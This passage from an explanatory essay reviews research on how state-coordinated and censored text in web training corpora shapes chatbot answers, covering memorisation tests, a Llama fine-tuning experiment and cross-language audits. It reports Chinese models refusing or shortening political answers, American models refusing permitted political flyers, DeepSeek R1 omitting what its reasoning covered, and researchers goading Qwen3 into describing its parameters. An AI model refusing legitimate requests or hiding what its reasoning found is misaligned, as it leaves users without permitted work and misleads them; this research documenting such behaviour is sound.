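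They searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189.5 million documents. Software first divided each text into words, since Chinese is written without spaces, and then listed every run of five consecutive words. In English, the sentence "The ministry said no one was hurt" has three such runs: "The ministry said no one", "ministry said no one was" and "said no one was hurt". The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between each web page and each state-coordinated article:

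similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b list how often each run appears in the two texts. The result is 0 if the texts share no runs and 1 if they have the same runs in the same proportions. If no run repeats within either text, the result is the number of shared runs divided by the square root of the product of the number of runs in each text.

A page counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2. An article and a page with 500 runs each would need to share 100 runs, which a copied passage of 104 words would provide. If the page had 2,000 runs instead, they would need to share 200. The threshold is low because a saved web page often includes adverts, menus and other articles.

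To test the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. Among the weakest matches, which scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of pairs and the other in 94.8%. Most of the matches therefore come from copying, though some are coincidences or stock phrases.

Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, overlap with government-scripted or government-approved articles. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, gives the highest rate, 2.1%, for mC4, one of the five web collections that make up CulturaX. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate, but the rate for pages with keywords for political leaders and institutions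 ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. It was highest for pages about full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

The study's best-known figure, which Princeton SPIA also quotes, is that the state-coordinated material is 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares all the matching text, wherever it appeared, with only the pages from Wikipedia's own site. The researchers also made a more even comparison, using the same method to search CulturaX for the text of about 746,000 Chinese Wikipedia articles. Those matched 0.13% of documents, which makes the state-coordinated material about 12 times as common. Even this may overstate the difference in a finished training corpus, because developers often add a separate full copy of Wikipedia, as RedPajama's developers did.

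In other ways 1.64% is probably too low, because the two collections cover only some of the text that the Chinese government influences. The match rate was higher when the researchers ran the same test with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the main state news agency, and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news.

Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Chinese is not comparable with these results because their list includes news outlets but not government departments, whose websites alone supply about 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The list also leaves out everyone who copies the news outlets.

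### Copies of copies

Chinese state-coordinated text gets into training data mainly through copying. Waight and colleagues checked the matching pages against Chinese government addresses and a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites. Only 12.2% of the matching pages were on one of these sites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The list is incomplete, so the true figure is probably higher, but a developer who blocked all of these sites would still have kept about 88% of the matching pages.

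The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua, the website of China's cabinet and a Communist Party site in Beijing. More surprisingly, they also include the sites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction, each with more than 1,500 matching pages.

Few of these pages reprint a whole article, and most share only a section with one. The research assistants often found that a page had no single subject because it combined several items. Waight and colleagues suggest that some matches arise because crawlers collect pages from newspapers that had to print the scripts, but they think it is more common for standard official phrases to spread through the Chinese internet as people reuse them. A match can therefore come from a local office that described its own meeting in the party's usual words, without anyone having sent it a script.

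Volume also matters, particularly in English, which governments use to address readers abroad. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from state-controlled Russian outlets and about 160,000 from Ukrainian state outlets. To compare the two countries' coverage, they had language models extract factual statements from a sample of articles and group them by topic. Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the English statements on most topics about Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia seized in 2014. A typical Russian statement was that Crimea "rejoined Russia", whereas a Ukrainian outlet used the word "annexed". The comparison excludes private newspapers, which provide most of the English-language reporting on the war, so a model's full training data on Crimea would be much less one-sided.

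FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so repeated crawls also add to the volume. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy from each web address, their 118 million articles fell to 58 million. Nearly all of the loss was in English, where the count fell from 79 million to 21 million, so each article had appeared almost four times on average. The multilingual corpus, which is organised by language rather than by crawl, shrank only from 39 million to 37 million.

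In a check of 3,000 articles that appeared more than once, 59% were identical in every copy, and the rest differed only slightly in their headers, footers or layout. The 58 million may still include many duplicates, because the same article at two addresses counts as two.

Repeated crawls of the same pages make models more likely to memorise a particular wording. They don't by themselves increase the state's share of the corpus, because they affect state media and other pages alike. When a government gets hundreds of newspapers to print the same sentence, the extra crawls multiply an already large number of copies.

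### Phrases that commercial models can finish

Anyone can inspect CulturaX, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their training corpora. Waight and colleagues wrote in Good Authority that the companies might have noticed the state-coordinated text and removed it, so the researchers tested the companies' models for traces of it.

The researchers used a statistical method to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and another 1,000 that are typical of the other text. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue, set to choose the most probable words. They then measured the edit distance between the model's ending and the real one, which is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer. They counted a phrase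 as memorised if the result was below 0.4. For example, if the real ending were "no one was hurt" and the model wrote "no one was harmed", four changes over 17 characters would give 0.24, and the phrase would count.

The five models in the original test, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases. Each model completed these at least as often as ordinary web phrases. Models reproduce only a small part of their training data, so these percentages don't measure how much state text the companies used. An earlier study estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised about 1% of its training data.

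The models are unlikely to have guessed the endings of the phrases just because official language is formulaic. The researchers estimated how predictable the phrases were and found that the state-coordinated ones were less predictable than the ordinary ones. It is harder to tell where the models saw them, because the phrases also appear on all those company websites. The team then tested longer text, using random three-sentence passages from scripts that many newspapers had printed, and models reproduced some of those too. The models' training data therefore probably included the scripted articles themselves, or at least long extracts.

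In 2026 the team repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, the page that presents the results, reports that newer and larger models had memorised more, and that models still completed state-coordinated phrases more often than ordinary ones. But the team had changed the method in two ways. It now looked for the ending anywhere in a model's answer instead of only at the start, which can raise a score but never lower it, and it rescored the old models the same way. It also told the newer models, but not the old ones, to continue the text directly without comment, because some newer models had otherwise analysed the phrase in English. That instruction may explain part of the increase since the first test. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within one model is more reliable, because both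 were tested the same way.

There is strong evidence that commercial models were trained on Chinese state-coordinated text, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it was included or what else the developers added to balance it. A memorised phrase doesn't show that the text changed a model's opinions, since a model may be able to finish a party slogan and still describe the party critically. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.88, between the political stances in open training corpora and those of the models trained on them, but a correlation across eight policy areas can't isolate the effect of any one source. To measure that effect, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with and without the text and compare their answers.

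## How that text changes a model's answers

Waight and colleagues did train copies of one model on different kinds of Chinese text and compare their answers. That experiment is the centre of a longer argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Text that the Chinese government scripted or selected is in the web corpora that developers use.
2. Commercial models have learned from it.
3. Training a model on it raises the favourability of the model's answers, meaning how well they speak of the government.
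4. Commercial models behave as this would predict: they speak better of a government when someone asks in a language whose press that government controls.
5. So government control of the media influences chatbots, including those that the government doesn't regulate.

The searches of CulturaX and the phrase-completion tests support the claims that the text is in the corpora and that commercial models learned from it. The other claims depend on the training experiment and on comparisons between languages. Even if every premise is true, commercial models could show the predicted pattern for some other reason, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study have other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all the results together.

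### One model, three kinds of Chinese text

The experiment used Llama 2 13b, partly because its developer, Meta, had trained it on very little Chinese. It had therefore probably seen almost no Chinese state-coordinated text. The researchers continued the pretraining of three copies, each on a different set of documents:

- newspaper articles that followed a central government script
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
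- random Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, leaving out any page that resembled the state-coordinated text

Each copy learned from 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added weights. They then post-trained every saved version and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions with answers, nearly all in English, so that each could respond to questions.

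The researchers asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, such as whether its courts are trustworthy and whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. GPT-4o compared each new version's answers with the original model's and chose the ones that reflected better on China. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted examples, it chose the new version's answer almost 80% of the time.

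All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But Waight and colleagues report that scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted news and then random web pages. This order is better evidence than the 80% figure because all three copies were trained on the same amount of Chinese text. However, the two kinds of news were matched only roughly, using categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have differed in subject as well as wording.

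The answers to two of the questions give a sense of the differences.

| Version of the model | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Random web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system with free voting |
| Unscripted news | No, a hybrid | Yes, but with problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
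| Scripted news | No, a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The researchers also put the questions in seven other languages to the versions trained on scripted news. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It was also large in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. These three share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. A model uses many of the same weights whenever the same characters appear, so training on a Beijing newspaper can change an answer in Japanese. Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so the mainland press might also affect the answers readers get there. Answers in English changed too, but less.

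The results were similar with Llama 3.1, a newer model, and when GPT-4o rated each answer by itself instead of against the original model's.

The experiment almost certainly overstates how much the same amount of text would do in ordinary training. The first 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, while Llama 2 was originally trained on about 2 trillion. If the examples had been spread evenly through that corpus, they would probably have had no visible effect. They had an effect here because the model was trained on them last in pretraining, and later training tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers give the same reason in Good Authority for treating this result with caution.

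One of the paper's reviewers raised a related objection, that real corpora mix government text with neutral and critical text, while the text used in this experiment was nearly all propaganda. The researchers replied that government text makes up a large fraction of the Chinese web pages about leaders and institutions, and that the model went through English post-training after learning from the scripted articles. Their first point is strong for a question about the Central Committee, where nearly a quarter of the pages matched, but much weaker for most other subjects. A better test would be to train large models from scratch with and without the state's text in its natural proportion, but the researchers judged that too expensive. Their experiment is good evidence that such text can make answers more favourable, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in any commercial model.

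### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain GPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues looked for a sign that state text had already affected these models' answers. In the experiment, the state's text had its largest effect on answers in Chinese. If commercial models were trained on similar text, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

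The first test used human raters, and the researchers registered its questions and design in advance. In November 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries, each in Chinese and English. They translated every answer into the other language, so that a rater saw both answers in the same language and didn't know which was the original. The nine raters were research assistants fluent in Chinese who had studied Chinese politics or grown up in China. They chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for the other questions.

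The second figure is close to chance, but the paper's supplement shows that the questions about other countries tended to fall into two groups that roughly cancelled out. Most raters preferred the Chinese-prompted answer in one group and the English-prompted answer in the other. Asking in Chinese therefore seems to change answers about some other countries, but not in a consistent direction.

A larger test found out more about which countries. It used 828 questions about China, Russia, North Korea, Germany, Britain and the United States, with models as judges. The Chinese-prompted answer about China was the more favourable one this often:

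| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model showed the larger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Favorable answers about two foreign countries are more consistent with the influence of state media than with ordinary patriotism in Chinese writing alone, since state media tends to defend friendly authoritarian governments as well as its own.

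The researchers had written all these questions themselves, so they also tested the models on questions from real people. They took 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free use of ChatGPT. A reviewer worried that these people might be unusual, so the researchers added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

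People use chatbots for politics only a small part of the time. The researchers estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. Of the 98 such requests in the sample, 29 were for information or an opinion, but 46 were for ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document. Any slant in that writing also reaches its readers, who may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

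### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language, as with Vietnamese, Turkish and Icelandic. A government that controls the press in such a country can control much of the text in that country's language. Spanish or Arabic would be less useful, because text in those languages comes from many countries.

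GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet answered about 134 questions on each country, in the country's own language and in English. The questions covered the country, its institutions, and leading politicians from the government and the opposition. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly score from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable than the English ones. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

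Models might work poorly in languages such as Turkmen, which has far less text on the web than English, and give blander, more polite answers in them. But Icelandic and Estonian are also small languages, and the press in Iceland and Estonia is free. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages. If the models' answers were simply more polite in languages like Turkmen, they should have been more favorable to those two countries as well, but the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. China was partly an exception, since answers about it were somewhat more favorable in the languages of less free countries than in English.

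The slant could instead be in the English answers. English-language newspapers may be especially harsh about countries without a free press, which would make answers in any other language look favorable by comparison. To check, the researchers repeated 30% of the questions with Spanish or Chinese in place of English. Chinese was the harder test because Chinese state media often defends authoritarian governments abroad. The pattern held in every case except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese replaced English.

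The result also held for other measures of media freedom. It was weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

These checks are strong evidence of a link between press freedom and favourable answers, but they don't show what causes it. A government that controls newspapers usually also intimidates bloggers, jails opponents and blocks websites. Training data in the local language could then contain little criticism even if it included no state newspapers. India is in the index's lowest category along with Turkmenistan, though India's government has nothing like China's system of scripts. The comparison across countries is evidence that political control over what people write influences models' answers, and state media is only one form of that control.

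### The same tests on 2026 models

By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, the companies had essentially retired all the models it tested. So Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, led a rerun on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

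Across 38 countries (the original 37 plus China), the correlation between press freedom and favourable local-language answers was −0.89, meaning that answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free. Differences in press freedom statistically account for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89 squared). That is very high for social science, but each country's score is an average over many questions, which removes much of the noise. Individual answers are much less predictable.

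The new figures aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, the rerun dropped any question that a model refused to answer in either language, while the original judged refusals like other answers. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its score covers only about two-thirds of them. The judges also changed. A panel of six models judged most of the new answers, but only one model judged those from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The problem clearly persists, but these changes make it hard to tell whether it has grown since 2024.

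### Other explanations for the language gap

People writing in Chinese might be kinder to China even without government pressure. They know the country better, many of them like it, and foreign journalists mostly report its problems. Waight and colleagues treat this as the main rival to their explanation and offer two good replies. First, in the training experiment, scripted news shifted answers more than other Chinese text did. Second, if people everywhere wrote kindly about home, answers in Norwegian should favour Norway, but in the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language showed no such advantage for the home country. National feeling probably explains some of the gap in Chinese, but not why the gap follows press freedom.

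Another explanation is that developers do much of their post-training in English, so a model might learn to give careful, balanced answers in English and carry the habit over only partly into Chinese. The researchers' results give this some support, because the scripted news had a smaller effect on Chinese answers when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. In their reply to a reviewer, they cited research in which post-training against toxic text in one language carried over to others, so a model's languages aren't entirely separate.

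The two explanations are compatible. State text may bias the model's Chinese answers, while weak post-training in Chinese fails to correct them. If so, a developer could narrow the gap with more post-training in Chinese, or by having the software translate every question into English first. Waight and colleagues mention both kinds of fix but think they would remove only a visible symptom. That seems right about translation, which would leave the English answers unchanged. More post-training might help if it taught the model to handle the subject better, not just to sound the same in both languages.

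Using models as judges also raises doubts about the results, especially because GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models. The strongest evidence for the results is that human raters had found the same gap in GPT-3.5. For the larger Chinese–English test, three research assistants also labelled a sample of answers, and the results barely changed when the researchers used those labels to correct statistically for the judges' errors. In the study of 37 countries, having GPT-4o judge the Claude answers also made little difference.

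There was no comparable human check for the 37 languages, however. GPT-4o did all of that translation, and the Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the local language instead of in English. A translator that softened criticism in Tajik could distort the comparison without any judge noticing. To explain the results, though, it would have to soften criticism mostly of the governments that control their press, which seems unlikely.

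### A kinder answer may still be true

The most serious limit of these studies is that they measured favourability and not falsehood. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

One chatbot answer about the factory explosion might say that four people died and the ministry had missed an inspection, while another says that four people died and the ministry has since doubled its inspections. The second is more favourable to the ministry, but both could be true. An answer that put the deaths at forty would be less favourable than either, and false. So when a Chinese answer is more favourable than an English one, either answer may be wrong, or they may just emphasise different things.

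Many of the questions had no answer that could be checked for accuracy. "What is your view on Xi Jinping?" has no correct answer, and whether China is a "totalitarian country" depends heavily on the definition. The scoring also ignored how much the two answers differed. The judges had to choose one even if they were nearly identical, and the human raters were told to guess when unsure, so a figure of 88% could come from large differences or from small, consistent ones.

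Ranking the answers about local elections by accuracy would give quite a different order from ranking them by favourability. The version trained on random web pages described China's electoral system as multi-party, which would mislead most readers. China has eight small parties besides the Communist Party, but they accept its leadership and don't compete with it for power. The version trained on scripted news gave a glowing answer made up mostly of praise and promises, which are harder to prove wrong. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news gave the most informative answer. It included the broadly correct point that candidates need government approval, but it also listed the requirement that candidates be Chinese citizens as unfair.

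The researchers ran one test, on childhood vaccines, with answers they could check. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in the main language of each of 59 countries, how many months old a child should be for a particular dose. They compared the replies with that country's official schedule. Each model gave the American age most often, between 65% and 78% of the time. Many countries recommend the same age as the United States, so the researchers looked separately at the 487 doses for which the country's advice was different.

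For those doses, the models were more likely to give the local age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in the country. GPT-4o did so about 8% of the time where 60% of the speakers lived there, and 16.8% of the time where 98% did. This suggests that a health ministry's publications can influence answers much as state news does, though even 16.8% is low. The question didn't name a country, so the American age wasn't strictly wrong, but a parent who asks in Japanese probably wants the schedule for Japan. The official text was accurate, but the models seem to have learned too little of it compared with the American schedule.

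The favourability results still matter. A model that describes a government more favourably has learned from text that also contains that government's false statements, and it would be surprising if it had learned only the tone. That is an inference, and to test it researchers would have to list specific false claims in the scripted articles and check whether training on the articles makes a model repeat them.

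An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots built on five leading Chinese-made models repeated or failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The audit can't isolate the effect of training text, because the Chinese government also has direct power over the companies that made those models.

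### Influence through text and control of the model

A government influences a model indirectly when it shapes what people publish and a developer later collects that text. It doesn't have to give the developer any orders, and it may not have chatbots in mind. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models this way, but they expect attempts in the future.

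A developer can control a chatbot's answers directly by training the model to avoid a subject, giving it hidden instructions or filtering its answers, either by choice or because the law requires it. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up South Africa's racial politics, its developer, xAI, admitted that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

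Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes many reports of DeepSeek refusing to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the mass detention of Uyghurs. Refusals like these are a fairly good sign of direct control, since a model wouldn't learn to decline questions from news articles. Researchers at the China Media Project also goaded Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into describing its internal parameters. This is weaker evidence, because models can invent rules as easily as citations.

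Comparing answers between languages can miss direct control. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer only 59% of the time, which makes the model look almost even-handed. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion website, explains that the model's English answers were already strongly pro-China. For example, they called the legal system "fundamentally fair and just" and used the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy".

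To detect this, the researchers compared models with one another in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of many paired contests into a single score for each competitor. If two models have scores a and b, the chance that a judge finds the first one's answer more favourable is

P = a / (a + b)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores about 40 on questions about China, on a scale where the average is 1. A judge should therefore find its answer more favourable to China than an average model's about 40 times out of 41, or 98% of the time. In an earlier test, DeepSeek's R1 model was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions.

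Such a high score in both languages suggests direct control but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek may also have trained its model on a larger share of Chinese text, whose phrases could carry over into English. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions to the base model, before any post-training. If it already praised whole-process people's democracy in English, the training text would be the likelier cause. Praise that appeared only after post-training would more likely come from the developer's choices.

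The distinction matters in practice because a developer can withdraw a hidden instruction within a day but can't do the same with what the model learned from millions of web pages. The results for GPT and Claude are more useful for telling the two apart, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that don't offer their chatbots in mainland China and so aren't subject to its content rules. Their models still describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese.

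## What official and censored sources leave out

An answer can also favour a government by what it leaves out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the factory explosion and it replies, "The fire was out by noon, and production resumed on Monday." Both statements are true, but most readers would conclude that nobody died. Omission here means leaving out a fact that would change what a reader concludes, without stating anything false.

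Omissions are harder to correct than false statements. The ministry's statement that no employees died was true, so there is no false sentence to mark, and deleting the statement wouldn't add the four deaths that the reply needs to mention. Similarly, a filter can remove "no one was hurt" from a training corpus, but it can't add a report that nobody collected.

Removing text can also create an omission. The Latvian company Tilde trained a model for 34 European languages and wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of it. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that blocking known propaganda sites wasn't enough. So they sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 groups by topic and discarded the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Because this kind of filter selects text by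 topic, it removes accurate reports about the war in Ukraine along with false ones. The model may still learn the facts from text in other languages, but it has less Russian text to learn them from.

### Two archives of true sentences

A hypothetical developer trains two models, each on a different archive of a city's newspapers for one year and otherwise on identical text. Both archives contain only true sentences. The first has 10,000 articles, 200 of them about a large protest in June. The second is the same except that censors have removed those 200.

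If someone asks "What happened in the city that year?", the first model's answer might include a new bridge, a flood and the protest, while the second's might have a football title in place of the protest. Nothing in the second answer is false, and a reader who had never heard of the protest would have no reason to ask about it.

Suppose someone asks both models whether there was a protest. The first can answer yes. The second learned nothing about the protest from its training data. Even if every sentence in that data is true, the model might answer falsely that the year was quiet, or describe a protest with a made-up date and cause. Its best possible answer is "I don't know," and post-training can make that answer more likely.

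A lack of reports looks the same in training data whether the press is free or censored, so a model needs information about the censorship to judge what the lack of reports means. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a large protest in any given year, and a free press would report one 95% of the time. If a free press reports nothing, the chance that there was a protest falls to about 5%. If censors remove every such report, there will be no reports whether or not a protest happened, so the chance stays at 50%.

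Deleting more articles from the second archive wouldn't restore the missing reports of the June protest. If a developer removed all the praise for the mayor, the model's answers might sound more balanced, but the model would still have no information about the protest. The developer would need to add other text, such as foreign news reports or court records. In real archives, censors rarely remove every trace of an event, and a notice about closed streets may remain. Real archives also lack some reports for reasons other than censorship, such as publishers blocking crawlers.

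### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Evidence that censorship affects language software predates chatbots. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by a Chinese company. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and when the researchers tried to create one on the "June Fourth Movement", they got an error message. Baidu Baike was also 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia, which made it attractive as training data.

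The researchers used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case. Software computes the numbers from the company a word keeps, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. One set of embeddings came from each encyclopedia, produced by the same algorithm. For each word t on a political subject, Yang and Roberts calculated

s(t) = average of cos(t, p) − average of cos(t, q)

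where p runs over favourable words, q runs over unfavourable ones, and cos is the cosine similarity between two words' numbers. A higher score means that the word appears in more favourable company. They used two lists of favourable and unfavourable words. One came from themes in Chinese propaganda, such as "stability" and "chaos", and the other was a general dictionary of good and bad words.

The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means that Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

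| Subject | Propaganda themes | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of these results are expected, and many of the differences are medium or large by the usual conventions. The exception is the last row, where dissidents scored more favorably on Baidu Baike than on Wikipedia by the general dictionary. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike had too little text about them to give their names any clear association. Of 18 such people, 12 had more links from pages on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller. A tone score can therefore miss an omission, or even make it look like approval.

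They then tested whether the differences would matter in practice by training programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples each time and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at about 83% with Baidu Baike and 82% with Wikipedia for the best type of program. But the programs with Baidu Baike's embeddings tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, wished Hong Kong the same democracy that Taiwan has. People labelled it positive, but one of these programs labelled it negative.

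Comparing Baidu Baike with Wikipedia can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the two sites have different writers and readers, and Baidu Baike contains added praise as well as omissions. Yang and Roberts treat Wikipedia as the nearest available substitute for an uncensored Baidu Baike. That seems reasonable, though China's block on Wikipedia has also discouraged people from contributing to it.

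### Refusals and short answers

A chatbot can leave out a fact because its training text lacked that fact, or because its developer trained or programmed the chatbot not to mention it. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tried to tell these causes apart. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations each. Many of the questions were about events and people that Chinese censors are known to suppress.

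When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range of 6% to 10%.

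Pan and Xu counted a response as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the right answer, so the category includes omissions as well as falsehoods. For example, a Chinese model described its government's control of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites, and wrote instead that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. That could be a deliberate diversion, but a model trained on the second archive might also give such an answer about a person missing from its text.

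The researchers offer three reasons to think that government rules, applied by the companies, explain much of the gap:

- If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should behave much better in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.
- On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese and American models were much more alike, so weaker technology or different customers can't be the whole explanation.
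- ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023.

The comparison between languages is useful but assumes that a Chinese company's English training text is much like an American company's. The 30 questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Pan and Xu chose them partly by checking that Baidu's censored search engine had information on their subjects. Censored training text would probably cover those subjects too, so a model with gaps in its training would also do better on these questions. ChatGLM is only one model, and the researchers say its academic origins may explain its openness.

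The refusals are better evidence of developers' rules, though Pan and Xu counted "I do not know" as a refusal, and that answer may sometimes be true. They don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the difference.

The two causes also overlap, because a government can regulate training text. In 2025 China's internet regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for crawling the web. Such rules could leave gaps in a model's knowledge even if it was never instructed to avoid any subject.

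*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tests whether models' refusals simply reflect general caution about violence and repression. It pairs questions sensitive in China with similar ones about other places, for example matching the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese question but not its counterpart. General caution can't explain this difference, although requiring only one of several models to show it is a weak standard.

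Some censorship happens in software around the model. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 model about 646 topics censored in China. The service blocked four with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned nothing for eight more. But the filter isn't the only cause. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found R1's censorship in other models trained on its answers, which wouldn't have inherited the filter.

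R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues compared the two. In 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning included words from the topic but the final answer included none. This shows that the model changed the subject, but not that it withheld facts it had learned, since it could have copied those words from the question. When the researchers had another DeepSeek model write answers from R1's reasoning, those answers contained words such as "transparency", "facts" and "data" more often than R1's own, which suggests that R1 had left out some of what its reasoning covered.

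American companies' models also refuse some political requests. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries, although the requests came from Australia. Individual models differed widely. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing.

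The Board couldn't determine the cause from the answers alone. Gemini 3 Pro's answer cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Training text, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. So a gap in an American model's answers may not come from its training text, even though its developer doesn't have to follow China's rules.

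### How to find a missing fact

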